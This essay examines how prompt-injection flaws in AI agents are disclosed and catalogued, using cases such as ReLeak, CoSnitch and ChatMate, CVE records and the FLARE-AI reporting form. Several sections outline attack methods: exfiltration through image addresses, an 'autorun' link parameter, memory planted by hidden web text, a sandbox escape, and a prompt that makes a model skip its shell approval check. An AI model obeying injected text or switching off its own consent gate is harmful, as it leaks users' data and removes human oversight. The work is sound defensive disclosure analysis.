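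Bargury argues that a vendor can block the reported wording, but somebody will find another, often on the same day. If the vendor then calls the vulnerability fixed, its customers relax although the risk hasn't changed. He attributes that risk to how much power vendors choose to give their agents, because an attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. He regards a successful injection as a demonstration of what that choice means, and thinks customers need to see such demonstrations to make informed decisions. He doesn't expect vendors to hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

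The history of Microsoft 365 Copilot partly supports him. On 3 December 2026, more than a year after Microsoft patched EchoLeak, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to steal data from the same product without a click. A customer who had read that Microsoft had fully mitigated EchoLeak could easily have thought this kind of theft was no longer possible.

The three attacks also illustrate what private reports can achieve, because Microsoft could repair each feature they exploited without making the model resistant to the email. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, the first attack put the data in an image's address and relayed it through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In the second, Copilot saved a file containing a link, and Microsoft's background software opened the link within eight minutes of the chat ending. The third ran code that sent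 data straight out of a sandbox, although Microsoft had documented the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic.

Simonovich's team at Cato Networks reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the team published 18 days after the last fix. If the team had published in August, attackers would have had working instructions for weeks or months before Microsoft released the fixes.

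Bargury accepts that vendors sometimes make risky choices without realising it, and says disclosures should then concern the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt. ReLeak fits this exception, as do Thacker's three leaks from an email assistant. Bargury still objects to treating every new wording as a vulnerability.

Bargury compares these wordings to malware. He notes that nobody privately reports each new malicious program to Microsoft or Apple. Researchers publish its hash, a short fingerprint that security software can use to recognise the file, and they don't claim that blocking one hash fixes malware. He is right that blocking one wording doesn't justify claiming a fix, but the comparison is a weaker argument for publishing immediately. Anyone can paste a published injection into an email, but a hash can't be used to rebuild the malicious program. Researchers also often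 find malware after criminals have started using it, while a hunter may be the only person who knows a new wording.

### Notice before publication

Google applies the same disclosure policy to AI flaws as to any others. It asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, and anyone who wants a reward must give it time to fix the flaw first. But Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", and it doesn't try to control which flaws researchers disclose or how. Its staff regularly comment on drafts that researchers send them.

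This policy is compatible with much of what Bargury wants, since the demonstration can still become public. The delay is easy to justify if the vendor plans to block an image or close a gap in a sandbox, but harder if it only plans to train the model against the reported text, because customers would be waiting for a repair that another malicious email could get past. A researcher can ask which repair the vendor intends before agreeing to a date.

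The flaw in the AI log analyst requires a different kind of notice. The vendor can't fully repair it, but within a few weeks it could tell customers that intruders can suppress alerts and that someone should check the logs of important systems. If the researcher waited for a complete repair, he might never publish, and customers would go on trusting the alerts.

### After a vendor declines a report

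A vendor that calls a behaviour intended has little reason to ask a researcher to keep it secret. Russell published his Copilot findings, and Tenable published its advisory on Copilot Chat although Microsoft planned no fix, so readers could judge the vendor's reasons in both cases.

A researcher should still check the terms he accepted when he submitted the report. Some programmes restrict the publication of every submission, including those they reject. Sending the vendor the draft and a publication date is also sensible, because vendors sometimes reconsider when the harm is explained more clearly. If users remain exposed, he can explain which feature is at fault and what they can turn off, but leave out the ready-made attack prompt. This loses some of the force of Bargury's "visceral examples", but a video can still show the result.

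Some researchers never receive a decision, because many AI companies offer no way to report a flaw. These researchers can ask a coordinating body such as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, to try to reach the company.

### One attack in four catalogues

Published reports often cite entries in public catalogues, four of which treat prompt injection differently from one another. One of the four is MITRE ATLAS, which lists attacks on AI systems and resembles the older ATT&CK catalogue.

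| Catalogue | Entry | How it treats prompt injection | Question for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | As a technique | What did the attacker do? |
| CWE | CWE-1427 | As a weakness | What kind of mistake made it possible? |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | As a risk | What should developers attend to first? |
| CVE | A number for each flaw in a product | Only as part of a particular vulnerability | Is my product affected? |

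These entries need not conflict, just as they don't for the PDF attack on Adobe's Reader, where ATT&CK records the method, CWE the kind of mistake and CVE the particular flaw. When Microsoft studied the links that plant recommendations, it filed them under AML.T0051 and used another ATLAS entry for the change to an assistant's memory. A CVE number would not have suited that study, because it described what many companies did to several vendors' assistants.

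CWE-1427 is narrower than the phrase "prompt injection" because it covers only mistakes in how a product builds its prompts. MITRE lists the phrase as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, whether through this weakness or others. MITRE D3FEND gives the phrase as a synonym for CWE-1427 without mentioning the other weaknesses, and it does not link CWE-1427 to any attack technique.

MITRE advises people classifying vulnerabilities that if a product built its prompt from a third-party source it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection, the root cause may be a different weakness. The email assistant's flaw might therefore belong under another CWE number, even though nearly everyone would call the attack prompt injection.

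One of MITRE's examples can be fixed completely. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and pastes whatever the user typed into the prompt. An attacker adds a request for a pirate's poem about a parrot. The developer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, so the input can't contain an instruction. An email assistant can't use the same fix because it has to accept ordinary sentences.

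MITRE's other example, an agent with a secret token in its system prompt, is less convincing. MITRE suggests adding an instruction never to repeat the token and claims this significantly reduces the risk, but an attacker can reword the request. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt, which is much better.

### What CVE records name as the flaw

CVE records for AI agents differ in whether they treat prompt injection as the flaw or as the way to reach it. CVE-2025-59532 concerns Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, which is supposed to write files only inside the user's project. A bug in the sandbox settings could let Codex accept a folder chosen by the model as the one where writing was allowed. The description identifies the sandbox bug as the flaw and doesn't mention prompt injection, although an injected instruction would be an obvious way to make the model choose the wrong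 folder.

The record for CVE-2026-2256 describes a command injection flaw in MS-Agent, the ModelScope project's toolkit for building agents. The flaw lets an attacker run operating-system commands through input derived from a prompt. The attack arrives through the prompt, but the flaw is in how the toolkit handles the resulting commands.

ChatMate, an attack that escaped from Copilot's sandbox, is a similar case. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* reports that hidden instructions in a document started the attack. But CVE-2026-32193 identifies a path traversal in Azure's container software, a flaw that lets someone reach files outside the permitted folder. The security firm Rubrik reported it in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid $48,000. A report that said only "prompt injection in Copilot" would have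 left out the path traversal that earned the payment.

Other records treat prompt injection as the main flaw. GCVE reproduces an Amazon record, CVE-2026-18733, titled "Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools". The tool normally asked a person for approval before running a command, but a crafted prompt could make the model set a parameter that skipped this step. By the rewording test, the root cause is that the model could turn off its own approval check. Amazon still filed the flaw under CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, and told users to upgrade to version 0.8.0.

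| Product and record | Flaw named in the record | Role of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | The sandbox trusted a folder chosen by the model | Not mentioned, but a possible route |
| MS-Agent, CVE-2026-2256 | Command injection | Route |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-32193 | Path traversal in container software | Route |
| Eclipse Theia, CVE-2026-46580 | Automatic loading of prompt files from a project | Result of loading the attacker's files |
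| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes, CVE-2025-64321 | Poor handling of prompt input, which exposed configuration files to changes | Cause |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-18733 | Prompt injection that bypasses approval | Cause, according to the title |
| GitLab, CVE-2026-15077 | Poor handling of untrusted text in AI code review | Cause |
| Millie chatbot, CVE-2026-4399 | Prompt injection | Cause |

A flaw in Eclipse Theia, a code editor, falls between the two groups. GCVE reproduces the flaw's record, which describes how a malicious project could supply files that changed the agent's system prompt. The developer can fix how the editor loads those files without making the model better at recognising instructions.

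The Millie record is the clearest case of an entry for prompt injection alone. Users could phrase questions so that the Millie chatbot gave prohibited answers or did unrelated work at its owner's expense. Under Microsoft's rules, much of this would be a content-related issue. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned the record's number and scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10, while GitLab gave 4.3 to a flaw that exposed information from other people's projects. The two used different versions of the scoring system, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The Millie record also lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed.

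The number of records under CWE-1427 is a poor measure of prompt injection. Vuln.today's list for CWE-1427 includes a flaw in Johnson Controls software that makes a program load an attacker's file in place of the right one, and no language model appears in the description. Somebody may have typed an extra digit when entering CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths for files. The count can also miss attacks that began with an injection, because path traversal, the flaw in ChatMate, has its own CWE entry.

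### Who may assign a CVE number

The CVE Program gives the organisation whose scope fits best the first opportunity to assign a CVE number. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes the 2024 rule, according to which this organisation is often the supplier. Amazon and GitLab therefore assigned the numbers for their own products. Someone who wants a number for a flaw in Copilot has to ask Microsoft first.

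The right of first refusal has time limits, and an assigner of last resort can act if the first assigner declines, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). MITRE fills this role for many products. It accepts a request from the person who found the flaw if the supplier will not ask for a number or cannot be reached, provided the claim is new and valid under the rules. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns numbers, has a similar practice, described in its *CVE Numbering Authority*. It asks the vendor's assigner first and proceeds on its own if that assigner rejects or disputes the report.

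A vendor can also dispute a record after publication, which MITRE says is more common than disputing it beforehand. An older edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* sent unresolved disputes up a hierarchy of supervising organisations. It also required an assigner of last resort to consult a vendor that assigns its own CVE numbers before publishing a record the vendor opposed.

A researcher in Russell's position could use this process, but he would have to show a security impact, which was the point Microsoft rejected. Tenable would have a stronger case because its attack took a file from another person's computer. In either case, a number would give customers a common name for the flaw and a record to consult, but it would not oblige Microsoft to repair anything.

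### Silent repairs on hosted services

Customers who install software need to know which version contains a fix. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can change it without any action from customers, and possibly without telling them. The CVE rules have explicitly allowed records for cloud services and AI since 2024, though the organizations that assign them keep some discretion. The rules encourage publication when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when other people need to take action or assess their risk.

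A flaw in a Microsoft service, unrelated to AI, illustrates the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that intruders read organisations' technical contact addresses and configuration details. Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026, discovered it on 9 November and repaired its service ten days later. It notified affected organisations, but an administrator who shared the notice wrote that there was "no public advisory or CVE yet". Customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft advised them to watch for phishing aimed at those contacts.

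Silent changes also make it hard to tell whether a prompt injection flaw has been fixed. Microsoft says that some of the memory attacks reported against Copilot no longer work, but it doesn't link them to specific fixes. A researcher whose prompt stops working can't tell whether Microsoft blocked the feature it exploited or the model just no longer follows that wording. A short public note, such as "Copilot no longer opens addresses that contain private data", would settle the question without helping attackers.

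### CoSnitch from report to publication

CoSnitch is an example of how long private disclosure can take. Varonis found that a link could open Copilot Personal with a question already filled in and make it run immediately. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the familiar "q" parameter in the address filled in the question, and an undocumented setting called "autorun" ran it. The setting had appeared in Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible.

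The injected question could make Copilot search the user's connected email, calendar or files. Copilot would then put the results in a web address and open it, sending the results to the attacker. In a separate attack, hidden text on a web page made Copilot store the attacker's instructions in its permanent memory when a user asked for a summary.

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced its first protections in February 2026 and the full fixes on 18 August. UNU adds that Microsoft published CVE-2026-24301 on the same day as the patch. The full fixes came about eight months after Varonis's report, whereas a strict 90-day deadline would have expired in March.

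Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack, which favours waiting. But the secret was not especially well protected, since outsiders had learned the setting by repeatedly questioning Copilot. For those eight months, users couldn't know that disconnecting their email from Copilot would reduce the risk. A brief warning in February about links that open Copilot might have helped them without revealing the word "autorun".

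Microsoft assigned one number to what Varonis counts as three vulnerabilities. It also gave a single number, CVE-2026-42824, to SearchLeak, another three-part chain, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. A single number is convenient for customers, who want to know whether the whole attack still works, but it fits the CVE Program's own test less well. Disabling "autorun" would not stop a web page from planting something in Copilot's memory, and protecting the memory would not stop Copilot from sending email to an outside server. If Microsoft had fixed only one of these flaws, readers of the record couldn't easily have known which danger remained.

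Microsoft also didn't disclose how it fixed the flaws, according to TechRadar, which guesses that Copilot now has instructions not to explain its safeguards. Those instructions alone would only make the flaws harder to discover, so one hopes that Microsoft also changed the setting, the web requests and the memory.

Users have no patch to install because Microsoft applied the fix on its servers, but TechRadar's advice that they have nothing to do may not hold for instructions planted earlier. Varonis found that these survived password changes and stayed until the user deleted them by hand. Unless Microsoft removed them too, a user who had asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page would still need to check Copilot's memory. The need for that check is a practical reason to record a flaw publicly even when the vendor repairs a hosted service.

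The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, a different kind of catalogue, also lists CoSnitch. The flaw is a hazard because it could cause harm but has no known victims, whereas an incident has already caused harm. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Personal as affected. Varonis names only Copilot Personal, so readers should check the original report before acting on the entry.

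### FLARE-AI

A researcher with a prompt that works on five companies' assistants may have to complete five forms and then find out whether any public database will accept a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for such cases. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the CVE definition but also covers harm unrelated to security.

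The researchers first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most had a field for the model's name but no separate fields for its version or how the reporter had accessed it. Only the forms from Google and CERT/CC included a question about whether the finding was already public or soon would be, although recipients said they needed this information to prioritise reports.

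FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. A report needs only six fields but can have up to 30.

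This would suit the log analyst. The person who found its flaw could answer that no harm had happened yet but that an intruder could use the flaw, without first having to prove that prompt injection is a vulnerability. The same would be true for hidden text that removes a penalty clause from a contract summary. The form doesn't determine whether the vendor must repair either flaw or pay for the report.

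The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests possible recipients among developers, coordinating bodies and databases. The researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients and have FLARE-AI send it. By default, the system keeps no central copy, so that there is no store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI improves reporting. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and the security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. These researchers complained about ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers then corrected. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems. This suggests that people can complete the form and that some recipients want the reports, but the team has left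 it to future research to measure whether more people report flaws or whether vendors repair them sooner.

Easier reporting could also add to the many duplicates and false reports that vendors already have to sort through, because a form that sends one report to dozens of organisations would send a false one just as widely. Longpre and colleagues don't test this. Most of the databases in their survey allow public disclosure, so a hunter who sends a working attack to one of them before the vendor has fixed the flaw could expose users and lose the reward.
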